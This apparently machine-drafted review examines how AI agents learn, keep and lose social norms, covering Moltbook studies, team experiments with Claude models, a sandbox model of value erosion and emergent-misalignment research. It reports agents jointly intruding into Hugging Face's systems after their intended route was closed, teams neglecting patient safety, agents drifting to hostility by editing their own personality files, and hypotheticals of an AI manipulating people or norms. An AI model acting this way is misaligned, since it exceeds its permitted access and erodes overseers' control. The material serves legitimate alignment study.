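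An actor receives an observation in words and adds any relevant memories. It may also ask itself questions, such as what kind of situation this is, and add the answers. A network then uses all of this context to predict what the actor will do next, and that prediction becomes the action.

In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and would come up in many more situations. If the banana were replaced with a plate, she wouldn't need a rule against eating the plate, because the network's weights already make that very unlikely.

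The ban on apples is an explicit norm, which people can put into words and which takes effect when it enters the context. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, are hard to put into words and are part of the weights. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. The 2024 paper divides the ways of teaching norms to a language model similarly. Written instructions and retrieved documents work through the context, while human feedback and constitutional AI change the weights. Leibo and colleagues consider changes to the weights much more robust.

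In this theory, a sanction is information from other people that enters an actor's context and reverses which of two actions the actor is more likely to choose. Suppose the office assistant would send a contract with probability 0.8 and withhold it with probability 0.2. If reading a curt reply changes those probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the reply was a sanction. The calculation does not involve points. A companion definition of sensitivity to sanctions requires only that the action become less likely, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would be enough.

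A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. The pattern must hold across a large group of people who are mostly strangers, so one family's habits don't count. The pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. This means that if an actor's memories of one response were replaced with memories of another, the actor would shift towards the new response, and the shift would grow with the share of memories replaced.

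Taken literally, the formula for a sanction includes events that are not sanctions. For example, a colleague's note that the supplier's inbox is full comes from another person and makes sending the contract less likely. Leibo and colleagues exclude such cases by saying that a sanction conveys approval or disapproval. The actor therefore has to recognise disapproval, and they think it learns to do this from its surroundings, as it learns everything else.

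### Telling this apart from reward

Rebukes inform bystanders as well as penalizing the people who receive them. If someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave, even though the prime minister never hears the remark. A reward-based account explains a rebuke's effect by the penalty to the learner, but a learner that only counted its own penalties would miss what the friend learned. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents would learn it because they had a public record of punishments to learn from.

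Leibo and colleagues argue that pattern completion can explain the same behaviour that incentives do, with fewer assumptions, because a modeller no longer has to decide in advance what people find rewarding. They don't deny that incentives matter. Their argument rests on simplicity, and they don't name an experiment that would settle it. The simplicity is also open to dispute, because a network fitted to a large part of human culture contains an enormous number of assumptions, even if no modeller wrote them down.

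An experiment could separate simple versions of the two accounts. Suppose the assistant knows that sending a contract earns 1 point and that nobody will rebuke it. The experimenter gives it memories of ten colleagues in the same position. In one condition, two of them withheld the contract, and in the other, eight did. An agent that cares only about its points would send the contract in both conditions, whereas a pattern-completing agent would withhold it more often when eight colleagues had.

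The experimenter could then do the reverse by keeping the memories fixed and deducting points without any message or record in the context. A reward learner would gradually stop sending contracts, while a pattern-completing agent with fixed weights would keep sending them as before.

The red-light experiment, in which most people waited although nobody enforced the rule, counts against the simplest reward account. But a reward theorist can add a reward for doing what others expect, and Leibo and colleagues can add the sentence "the goal is to maximise points" to the context. Results like this could therefore rule out particular models, but probably not either general approach.

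Both accounts apply to language models, but at different stages. During approval training, a number is used to adjust the model's weights. After release, the model normally receives no such number, and a rebuke can affect it only as text.

### Text in place of drives

The strongest argument against raising a machine like a child was that disapproval has no effect on a learner that doesn't already mind it. Language models may offer a way round this, because the people who wrote their training text did mind. They felt ashamed, apologised and changed their behaviour, and they wrote about it. A model trained on that text may therefore behave better after a rebuke simply because people in the text usually do, even if it lacks the drives that led them to change.

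In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri similarly argues for nurture over nature. He uses "nurture" to mean an AI's training data and procedure, and "nature" to mean things like its hardware and architecture. He wants alignment researchers to think of themselves as parents. In the comments, Steven Byrnes objected that a human-like childhood requires the AI to do certain things and not others, and that if programmers build in those tendencies, the AI has a good deal of "nature" after all. Viteri agreed that programmers must shape how the AI interacts with its surroundings, but thought a little shaping could be enough.

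A further objection in that discussion, and a harder one to answer, is that a system trained only to predict text says "I'm hungry" where other people would, never because it is hungry. If engineers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal wouldn't help it predict what other people say. The same should be true of disapproval. The model can describe shame accurately and write an apology without anything in it that makes disapproval matter.

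This shows that predicting a norm differs from holding it, but the difference is smaller in a system that acts on its predictions. Yudkowsky's paperclip AI had a goal separate from its predictions, but under the theory of appropriateness an agent doesn't need one. An actor that does what it predicts a discreet assistant would do will withhold contracts even when nobody is watching, because discreet people do.

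Such an actor may lack a lasting disposition. Leibo and colleagues noted in 2024 that people could often ask a model to drop its values. A line of text describing the actor's moral character could make the same model behave like a righteous person or a psychopath. In that case the discretion belongs to the character in the prompt, and a different prompt replaces it. Approval training may tie the model more firmly to one character. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards models for passing automatic checks on tasks such as coding, and this could give a model aims that didn't come from imitating anyone.

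The theory also doesn't explain how a person first acquires a culture. Leibo and colleagues begin with an adult who already has one, and deliberately take no position on nature and nurture. They can explain how a culturally trained adult responds to a frown, but they leave open whether a child could have acquired that training without caring about frowns. Byrnes could therefore accept much of their account of adults and keep his account of infants.

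### What agents do on Moltbook

The theory predicts that newcomers to a population of such actors will adopt its norms by observing sanctions. In small experiments, language models can settle on shared names for things and often go along with a majority. In NormGym, however, they learned little from watching others. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that researchers have recorded since late January 2026, is a much larger and messier test.

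Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for norm enforcement in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. Most comments were neutral, but replies to instructions were more often cautionary than replies to other posts, with phrases like "unsafe" or "don't do this". Insults were rare in replies to either kind of post.

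This is enforcement only in a weak sense. Keyword matching can't distinguish a rebuke from a passing mention of risk, and posts that recommend an action give readers more to warn about. The models could also have learned to issue such warnings in training, before they interacted with each other. Manik and Wang have no data on whether anyone heeded the warnings.

Later and larger studies suggest that few agents did. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the network's first 40 days on record. They found that 91.4% of agents that posted never returned to their own threads, whereas on Reddit 30–40% of posters take part in the discussion they started. Only 1,084 comments received a downvote. A group can hardly enforce norms when its members rarely express disapproval or return to read replies.

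The agents did respond to instructions. Many run on OpenClaw, open-source software that by default activates an agent every 30 minutes. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the platform's instructions from archived copies of the files. New posting limits changed behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until the platform added it to the checklist as an explicit step. The agents' apparent community habits were largely the result of these instructions.

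In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested directly whether individual agents changed. They define AI socialisation as a change in observable behaviour that sustained interaction causes, beyond any change due to an agent's own drift or outside events. They turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped each agent's posts into consecutive sets of ten. If feedback influenced an agent, its next ten posts should be closer in meaning to the three highest-scoring posts of the previous ten and further from the three lowest-scoring.

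For example, if an agent's average distance from its popular posts fell by 0.05 and its distance from its unpopular ones rose by 0.03, it would score 0.08. The actual scores clustered around zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post had no measurable effect either, since an agent's next 20 posts were no more similar to that post, on average, than its previous 20.

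These tests measure topics and wording, which reflect values only indirectly. If an agent stopped publishing its owner's passwords after a rebuke but kept writing about the same subjects, the tests would barely detect the change. Agents also received so little feedback on the platform that the result can't show how they would respond to a community that enforced its norms vigorously.

There is some contrary evidence. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists as a known risk that agents shift their content towards whatever gets upvotes. It also cites a finding that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data. The second drift would be the opposite of socialisation, because the agent would be reverting to its earlier training.

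Human interference makes this evidence harder to interpret. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with the right access key could post as a registered agent. A researcher found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

### When responsibility belongs to the team

Joining a group can change what a model does even if it learns nothing there. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same jobs. All the agents were Claude models and were supposed to cooperate.

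One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the 95% target. Even with perfect diagnosis, that comes to (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient.

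Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 36 with Opus 4.7, and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability didn't always widen the gap. On a second task, running a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

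Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. On the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that labelled the behaviours also knew each run's outcome, which might have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

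Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. The document seems to have worked differently from appointing that programmer, because it made agents more cautious in their own part of the job but no more likely to check the whole system.

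The single agent and the team had the same weights, so the team hadn't taught its members to care less about patients. Pattern completion would naturally explain the difference, since a programmer responsible for one module usually writes that module and leaves the rest to others. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task can also be good conduct. But a concern for patients that disappears when someone else might be responsible is weaker than tests of the model on its own would suggest. If eight office assistants each prepared one page of a letter to a supplier, each might notice that the pages together disclosed a contract but not think it their job to object.

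### Where a lasting change would have to be

If an agent did pick up new habits from a group, it would need some way to store them. Researchers disagree about how much Moltbook agents can store. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as having no memory that persists between sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou say they have their own memory. Both may be right about some agents, since owners run the software on their own machines.

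An agent might store socially learned values in SOUL.md, a file that describes its personality. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that agents' behaviour depends mainly on this file, so they resist social feedback but respond strongly to edits to the file. Some owners let agents edit it themselves, and in documented cases an agent's personality has drifted and the agent has become hostile. Such a change can last for months, but only the agent's notes have changed. Restoring the original file would restore the old behaviour, and copying the new file to another agent would probably pass on the new behaviour in seconds.

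A change to the weights requires further training. Leibo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that communities could run their own copies of a model and keep training them on members' reactions. Software would detect approval and disapproval in what people wrote and use them as a reward. This would be much closer to an upbringing than anything on Moltbook, and it would carry similar risks. In 2016, for example, a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive remarks. Leibo and colleagues therefore recommend checking whose reactions deserve trust, and testing a newly learned norm before the model acts on it.

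Habits could also end up in a model's weights without anyone planning it. Models write a growing share of the text online, and developers train new models on online text. Norms that agents developed among themselves could therefore enter the next generation of models. Leibo and colleagues warn that these norms might drift away from human values if people had no way to sanction the machines. Zerhoudi and colleagues have already published their collection of Moltbook posts as a public dataset, which developers could use for training.

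## Whether socially acquired values last

Developers usually train a model more than once. After a year among discreet colleagues, the second office assistant might be trained further on practice jobs, scored by software that checks only whether it finished them. If sending a supplier the contract finishes a job, this training rewards the assistant for leaking it.

Brennan and colleagues built a mathematical model of how much discretion would survive training that rewards only the finished task, which they call a sandbox. They begin with a real case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed about 1,200 agents in isolated computing environments and gave each a cybersecurity task. For 30–40% of the targets, the intended route was closed. The agents used a shared software registry as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that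 hosts AI models. Investigators also found agents that refused or held back. The case shows why later training matters, although, as Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how the agents came to behave this way.

### Copies that succeed or fail together

The model tracks a lineage, meaning all the copies of one agent. In each round, every copy faces the same situation and either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action leave a fixed number of successors, and the rest leave none. This selection represents cases such as a customer giving the next job to whichever copy did the last one well, or a platform cutting off a copy that broke a rule.

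Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds and conduct in the rest. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but a lineage whose copies all do so dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Suppose a lineage starts with 1,000 copies, each successful copy leaves two successors and the others leave none, and four of the next five rounds reward the task. If 80% of copies choose the task in every round, the lineage grows to about 2,620. It grows to about 2,100 if 90% do, stays at 1,000 if half do, and disappears if they all do.

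Brennan and colleagues prove that a lineage grows fastest in the long run when it takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. This result depends on all the copies facing the same circumstances. If each copy's circumstances varied independently, always choosing the task would be best.

This is an odd standard of good conduct. If colleagues wanted a certain kind of document sent in 80% of cases, they would want the assistant to ask rather than withhold one in five at random. As Brennan and colleagues point out, the model doesn't include asking as an option.

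### Three ways of choosing

The simplest of the three policies always chooses the task. No policy grows faster in a sandbox, so good results there are weak evidence of how an agent will behave elsewhere. In a simulated human environment with 144 kinds of situation, people rewarded conduct in 61% of rounds, so a lineage with this policy would last 1.6 rounds on average.

The second is the fixed-weight policy, which breaks the rule when the task is valuable enough. The simulation included a range of situations in which people never rewarded the task. Even with the best possible weights, and with the rule's importance at 2.5 on a scale that ran to 3, the policy broke the rule more than half the time once the task's value passed 3.4. A designer could prevent this by giving the task no weight, but the policy would then choose the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always wanted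 it done.

The third policy is that of the tally-keeping agent. In each kind of situation, its chance of choosing the task is

(α + times the task was rewarded) / (α + β + times the situation arose)

where α and β are imaginary cases, for the task and for the rule, that the agent starts with. In the simulation, this policy overtook the best fixed weights after about 1,260 rounds, or roughly nine encounters with each kind of situation. The value of the task doesn't appear in the formula, so a lucrative deal can't buy the agent off. Only a change in what the environment rewards can shift it.

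### How quickly a sandbox undoes the lesson

Suppose people never want a certain kind of document sent out, and the agent has learned this from *n*_H encounters. It then goes into a sandbox and meets the same situation *n* more times, and each time the sandbox rewards sending the document. The chance that it breaks the rule is now

(α + *n*) / (α + β + *n*_H + *n*)

With α = β = 1 and 100 lessons in discretion, the agent enters the sandbox with a 1/102 chance of leaking, or about 1%. It then takes 100 contrary encounters, one for each lesson, to bring the agent back to even odds (101/202), as in the earlier example with 40 lessons.

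The first leak comes much sooner because small risks add up. The chance of a leak is about 2% at the second encounter and 11% at the twelfth, but the chance that the agent has leaked at least once by the twelfth is about 52%. Someone who spot-checked it at that point would still see it decline nearly nine times out of ten.

| Lessons in discretion | Contrary encounters before the disposition reverses | Encounters before a first leak is more likely than not | Chance of a leak at that encounter |
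|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 27% |
| 100 | 100 | 12 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 | 4% |

With 100 times as many lessons, the reversal takes 100 times as long to arrive, but the first leak takes only about nine times as long. Early in the sandbox, the chance of a leak at the *n*th encounter is roughly *n*/*n*_H, so the chances over the first *n* encounters add up to about *n*²/(2*n*_H). A first leak becomes more likely than not when this total reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), after about 1.18√*n*_H encounters.

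Running many copies raises the chance of a leak. If a firm ran 100 copies of the agent with 100 lessons, the chance that at least one would leak at its first encounter, before the sandbox has had any effect, is 1 − (101/102)^100, or about 63%. A lesson that makes one assistant reliable enough for an office may be far too weak for a product with thousands of copies.

All this assumes that the agent never discounts old lessons, but the simple learner that moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result does. Even if a long upbringing had reduced its chance of leaking to zero, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.9^*n* after *n* contrary encounters in the sandbox. This is 47% after six encounters and 52% after seven, so seven are always enough to reverse its disposition. If it moved only a hundredth of the way each time, it would take 69 encounters to guarantee this.

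Forgetting also helps an agent keep up when people change their minds and recover quickly from bad training. An agent with a perfect memory that spent its first 100 encounters in a sandbox would need 100 lessons from people to get back to even odds. But a forgetful agent stays discreet only while it keeps returning to people who reward it.

### Rules that cannot erode

A prohibition removes the forbidden action, so no amount of contrary training brings it back. Brennan and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of a strong initial belief. Raising β gives the agent more imaginary experience of the rule before it starts, and an infinite β is a prohibition. The table shows how raising β helps when the designer is right about the rule, and how it hurts when people want the rule broken 5% of the time. In every row α is 1, and 139 is the average number of encounters with each kind of situation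 in their main simulation.

| Starting belief | If the rule is right: expected violations in 139 encounters | After 100 lessons: contrary encounters before reversal | If the rule is wrong: chance that 100 copies survive 139 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.5 | 100 | 92% |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | 199 | 31% |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,099 | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | Never | 0.1% |

The last column looks alarming because, in the model, any copy that refuses a task people want done leaves no successors, so a lineage ends if all its copies refuse at once. This rule is harsher than ordinary practice, since few offices would scrap an assistant for one overcautious refusal.

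In an appendix, Brennan and colleagues let copies that wrongly refuse keep some successors. The best policy may then be to refuse every time until the evidence that people want the task done passes a threshold. Such an agent first leaks after a number of contrary encounters proportional to the number of its lessons, rather than to the square root of that number. So the early leaks come largely from how the original agent acts on its tally, choosing at random in proportion to its estimate. An agent that acted on its best judgment each time could be both teachable and reliable for much longer.

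Writing a rule down doesn't create a prohibition in this sense either. In the model, a prohibition requires that the chance of a violation be exactly zero, but an instruction to a language model only makes violations less likely. Training stored the first office assistant's confidentiality rule in the same kind of weights as everything else it learned, so later training could gradually erase the rule too. To guarantee that the rule is never broken, the developer would need something outside the language model, such as an email system that blocks contracts from leaving the firm.

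### What small neural networks keep

Neural networks don't keep explicit tallies, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether small ones would behave similarly. Each network took the importance of the task and of the rule as input and output a probability of choosing the task. One kind learned to predict which action people would reward, and the other learned to repeat its own rewarded actions using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. Some networks trained only on the newest example, while others also replayed examples from their whole history.

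All the networks first learned from simulated people, with about 139 encounters per situation, and then went into the sandbox. After 21 sandbox encounters per situation, the predicting network with full replay had a 12% rate of breaking rules that people never wanted broken, close to the tally-keeper's 13%. Without replay, the predicting network's rate was more than 97% after an average of only 3.5 encounters.

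Replay had an even larger effect on the REINFORCE networks. After ten sandbox encounters, the network always broke the rule without replay and never broke it with replay. However, these networks had learned to always choose the action people rewarded more often, even where people were divided. In the model, this is a serious failure because a lineage that never varies its choice eventually dies out, but siding with the majority could be sensible for a single assistant.

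Replay also preserves bad lessons. When the sandbox came first, with about 14 encounters per situation, the predicting network with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds with people. Without replay, its rate of rule-breaking fell below 10% within about 30 rounds.

For a language model, replay would mean mixing examples from its earlier social training into all later training. Brennan and colleagues suspect that this would help the model keep its values, and they propose an experiment that trains an open-weight model on human feedback and in a task-only sandbox, in both orders. No one has run it yet, so the evidence on language models comes from experiments with other aims.

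### Whether language models keep what training gave them

Developers or researchers chose the values in these experiments, so the results show how well values last when they are trained in, rather than when they are acquired through social interaction. When a model learns a behaviour seems to affect how long it lasts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding that further fine-tuning, meaning extra training on a smaller set of examples, quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in the original training on text is far more robust. This fits the idea that more training makes behaviour last longer, since the original training uses vastly more text, but the two kinds of training may also change different parts of the network.

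*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed on contested topics while they were being trained as assistants. Fine-tuning on example conversations shifted these opinions substantially and very early. Models trained on real chats with GPT-3.5 became more neutral, while models trained on Alpaca, another popular dataset, tended to take supportive stances. Later training on people's preferences between replies changed little. Example conversations can therefore influence a model's opinions more than later preference training does, at least when the preferences aren't aimed at those opinions.

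Training on tasks that software can grade, such as mathematics and programming, most closely resembles the sandbox. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) examines which parts of a model's earlier alignment are most vulnerable to such training. Training on programming may do relatively little harm. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites a comparison in which fine-tuning on code damaged safety less than fine-tuning on general chat or helpful answers, apparently because code requests have little in common with the examples that teach safety. The paper also cites evidence that as few as ten hostile examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that even harmless examples can weaken it.

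That last finding doesn't fit the tally-keeping agent. Its discretion about contracts erodes only when it is rewarded for agreeing to a request for one, so a month of unrelated work would leave that discretion intact. Language models don't keep separate tallies, so general training in being helpful could weaken an assistant's discretion even if none of the practice jobs involved anything confidential.

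A narrow lesson can also spread widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that some became hostile and deceptive on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined copies of models saved throughout this kind of training and found that the models mastered the narrow task first and became misaligned later. Stopping early usually avoided the misalignment, though in some cases it meant stopping at 75–87% of full progress on the task. The experimenters had no intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it at 3% of the usual learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

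A small amount of contrary training may therefore be fairly safe if someone watches for the point where it stops being safe. For the tally-keeper, however, the risk starts to rise with the first contrary reward.

What happens inside the model is less clear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a misaligned model with the assistant it came from and with the base model from before assistant training. From about the thirtieth layer onwards, the misaligned model's internal activity moved away from the assistant's and closer to the base model's. This happened even on harmless text, which the paper interprets as a general erosion of alignment. If so, the model had partly lost what it learned in assistant training and reverted towards the base model. But the measurement follows only one direction in the network's activity, so it can't rule out that the model also learned something new.

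Deliberate training in good character can slow this down. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) took two versions of a model, only one of which had gone through reinforcement learning meant to instil beneficial traits, and fine-tuned both to give bad medical advice. Both got worse at medical questions. On a test of misalignment in other areas, scores fell by 0.36 without the earlier training and by 0.08 with it. On a test of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, the falls were 0.27 and 0.16. The earlier training mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other areas, but was less successful at preventing the bad medical advice itself. It is not known whether reactions from a community could have the same effect.

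### Groups that change their members

A socially acquired value can also weaken because the people who upheld it have left. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell measured how long a group would keep up an arbitrary tradition. They used a visual illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who judge it alone say it moves about 4 inches, but Jacobs and Campbell filled most of each group with stooges who said about 16, and the real participants went along with them. They then replaced the members one at a time, first the stooges and later the participants, until nobody in the room had met a stooge.

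Exaggerated estimates lasted for four or five of these generations after the last stooge had gone, then returned to normal. Each newcomer compromised between what the others said and what the light seemed to do. These conditions made it hard for a tradition to last, because nobody punished low estimates and everyone could look at the light. Enforced norms should last longer. So should conventions, because people have no private reason to abandon them. For example, a newcomer to an office has no evidence of her own about whether the day should come first in file names.

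Such conventions can still collapse quickly. Centola and colleagues (2018) paid people in ten online groups of 20 to 30 whenever two partners chose the same name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. When the confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more, nearly everyone else switched. Smaller minorities had little effect. The established name had seemed stable until then, so a norm's past stability may be a poor guide to how close it is to collapse.

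The figure of a quarter depends on the setting. The participants had no reason to prefer either name, and in Centola and colleagues' model, people with longer memories are harder to tip. In an office, a few new agents that always leaked might change everyone's expectations without changing anyone's values. *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* builds on the same distinction, assuming that people quickly revise their view of what a group expects, while their own standards change slowly and depend partly on their character.

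Good and bad lessons may also differ in how long they last. The tally-keeper treats them alike, but *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* cites evidence that people adopt selfish norms more readily than cooperative ones because, it argues, other people's selfishness gives them an excuse to do what already benefits them. If artificial agents benefited from leaking, as the office assistant does, a discreet newcomer might start leaking in a leaky office faster than a leaky newcomer would become discreet in a discreet one.

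### Childhood and later surroundings

Twin studies offer some evidence about whether what parents teach lasts after their children leave home. They divide the differences between people into a part due to genes, a part due to the home that siblings share, and a remainder that includes luck and measurement error. If a trait correlates at 0.50 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, the simplest method estimates the genetic part as 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 50% and the shared-home part as 2 × 0.25 − 0.50 = 0, which leaves 50% for the remainder.

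Real results for adult personality look much like this, according to Byrnes's review in *Heritability* (2025). In adoption studies, adoptive siblings are not much more alike as adults than strangers are. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* adds that identical twins raised apart correlate about as closely as those raised together.

These findings concern only differences within the range of ordinary homes, mostly in rich countries. If every home teaches children not to steal, that teaching may affect all the children deeply, but it can't explain differences between them. Parents may also affect each of their children differently, and the simple method counts those effects in the remainder. Some things that people get from their early surroundings do last, such as accents, religious affiliation and loyalty to a political party. The shared home strongly affects which party people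 support but doesn't strongly affect how liberal or conservative they are, so upbringing seems to influence which group a person joins more than what that person wants from it.

Byrnes thinks children take an active part in acquiring their values. They decide whom to admire, often choose slightly older children over their parents, and drop ideas that stop suiting them. He expects a brain-like AI to be similar and to keep learning after it leaves its makers, just as grown children who move to a distant city often find that new habits suit them better. He suggests ignoring the AI's childhood as a first approximation, because its eventual behaviour will depend on its innate drives and the world it lives in.

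He then qualifies this by noting that people from very different cultures do end up with different ideas of a good life, and that severe neglect in childhood can do lasting damage. An AI might take irreversible actions before later experience had time to correct its early lessons. It might also edit itself to lock in what it wanted when young, which is much easier with software than with a brain. In either case, early training would matter more for an AI than for a child.

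Twin studies can't settle how far this applies to artificial agents. Copies of the office assistant are like identical twins who grow up in different offices, but designers can give them upbringings far outside the human range and decide how much they keep learning afterwards. The tally-keeper counts early and late lessons equally, so a short childhood followed by a long career would leave little trace. It would leave almost none in the forgetful learner. An agent whose designers stopped its learning at the end of childhood would keep everything it had learned by then, including any mistakes.

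### When nobody can punish the agent

People who learn norms from others' approval usually remain dependent on others, who can shame or exclude them, but a very capable AI might not be dependent in this way. Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks that the desire for approval keeps people decent only while they have roughly equal power and can catch one another misbehaving. An AI that wanted admiration and had nothing to fear could get it more easily by brainwashing people than by behaving well. It might even alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

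The optimist points to pride, which can depend on imagined approval. Some people try to live so that Jesus, or a favourite cartoon character, would think well of them, and nobody tries to win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it.

The pessimist doubts that such pride could last without occasional contact with people who can object, since people in isolation or with unchecked power often start to behave irrationally or badly. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Lee had to face elections and foreign governments. The optimist also suggests that any need for occasional correction may come from an adjustable feature of the brain, which designers could set differently in an AI.

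Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent had a setting of this kind, which stopped its internal reward from updating whenever its caregiver was absent. But such an agent also stops correcting its errors when nobody is there to approve or disapprove.

The pessimist also worries about slow drift. Suppose an AI wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect their norms. It might never break a norm, yet gradually nudge the norms towards accepting a life of drugged pleasure. The optimist answers that an AI with any foresight would notice the pattern and, if it took its norms seriously, disapprove, whereas human cultures drift because nobody is in charge of them. The pessimist finds this inconsistent, because the optimist wants the AI's pride to ignore consequences that would be a reason to abandon a norm but consider those that would be a reason to protect it. Byrnes thinks the drift is a real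 danger but not inevitable, and that avoiding it depends on the balance between the drives.

An agent's values could start to drift without anyone planning it. As an office came to rely on its assistant, colleagues might stop complaining when it sent out something it shouldn't have, because they needed its goodwill or no longer read its mail. An agent that learned from their reactions could take each silence as permission, and its mistakes would gradually stop having consequences for it. Brennan and colleagues assume that the agent's actions don't affect what the environment rewards, so their estimates of how long a lesson lasts would no longer apply.

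## How much socially acquired values vary from group to group

Suppose a firm puts copies of the second assistant in ten offices where nobody has decided whether file names should start with the year or the day. A year later, the offices might all have the same habit, or the habit might differ from office to office. Even very simple learners can produce either outcome, depending mostly on where their feedback comes from.

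### Feedback from inside and outside the group

In the first case, each office learns only from itself. It starts with one vote for each format. Each time someone names a file, the chance of picking year-first equals its share of the votes, and the chosen format gains a vote. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. If the first file is year-first, the second will be too with probability 2/3, so the probability that both are year-first is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that both are day-first is also 1/3, as is the probability of one of each. After ten files, every possible number of year-first files, from 0 to 10, is equally likely.

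Each new vote changes an office's split less as votes accumulate, so the split eventually settles, but chance determines where. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard result that the final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such offices would differ by 33 percentage points on average, and one office in five would use the same format more than 90% of the time. If people favoured the majority format, as in Boyd and Richerson's rule, everyone in an office would come to use the same format, but different offices could still end up with different formats.

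Now suppose the feedback comes from an outside archive, which rewards year-first 80% of the time and day-first the rest, regardless of what the office has been doing. Assistants that count these rewards and choose in proportion to them all converge on using year-first 80% of the time, as in Brennan and colleagues' model of socialization. After 100 rewards, about two-thirds of the offices would be within about four percentage points of that figure.

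Most real groups get both kinds of feedback. If a tenth of the votes came from the archive and the rest from the office's own choices, all ten offices would still end up at 80%. This follows from a theorem in Pemantle's survey that the effect of luck disappears in the long run if every option always gains some votes. But the average distance from 80% shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to *n*^−0.1, where *n* is the number of files, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many files. An office that was 30 points away after ten files would on average still be 15 points away after 10,000. A little outside feedback may therefore guarantee eventual agreement but produce little of it in any period that matters to the firm.

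### Partners that trained apart

Like an office whose staff learn only from one another, two AI agents that train only with each other can settle on conventions that outsiders don't share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine, since they are worth more. But if two agents from different pairs meet, and each chooses the lever its own pair settled on, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do far better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that strangers can single out.

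The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. The best possible score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. They measured how well each agent played with its training partner and with agents that had trained separately by the same method.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
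|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

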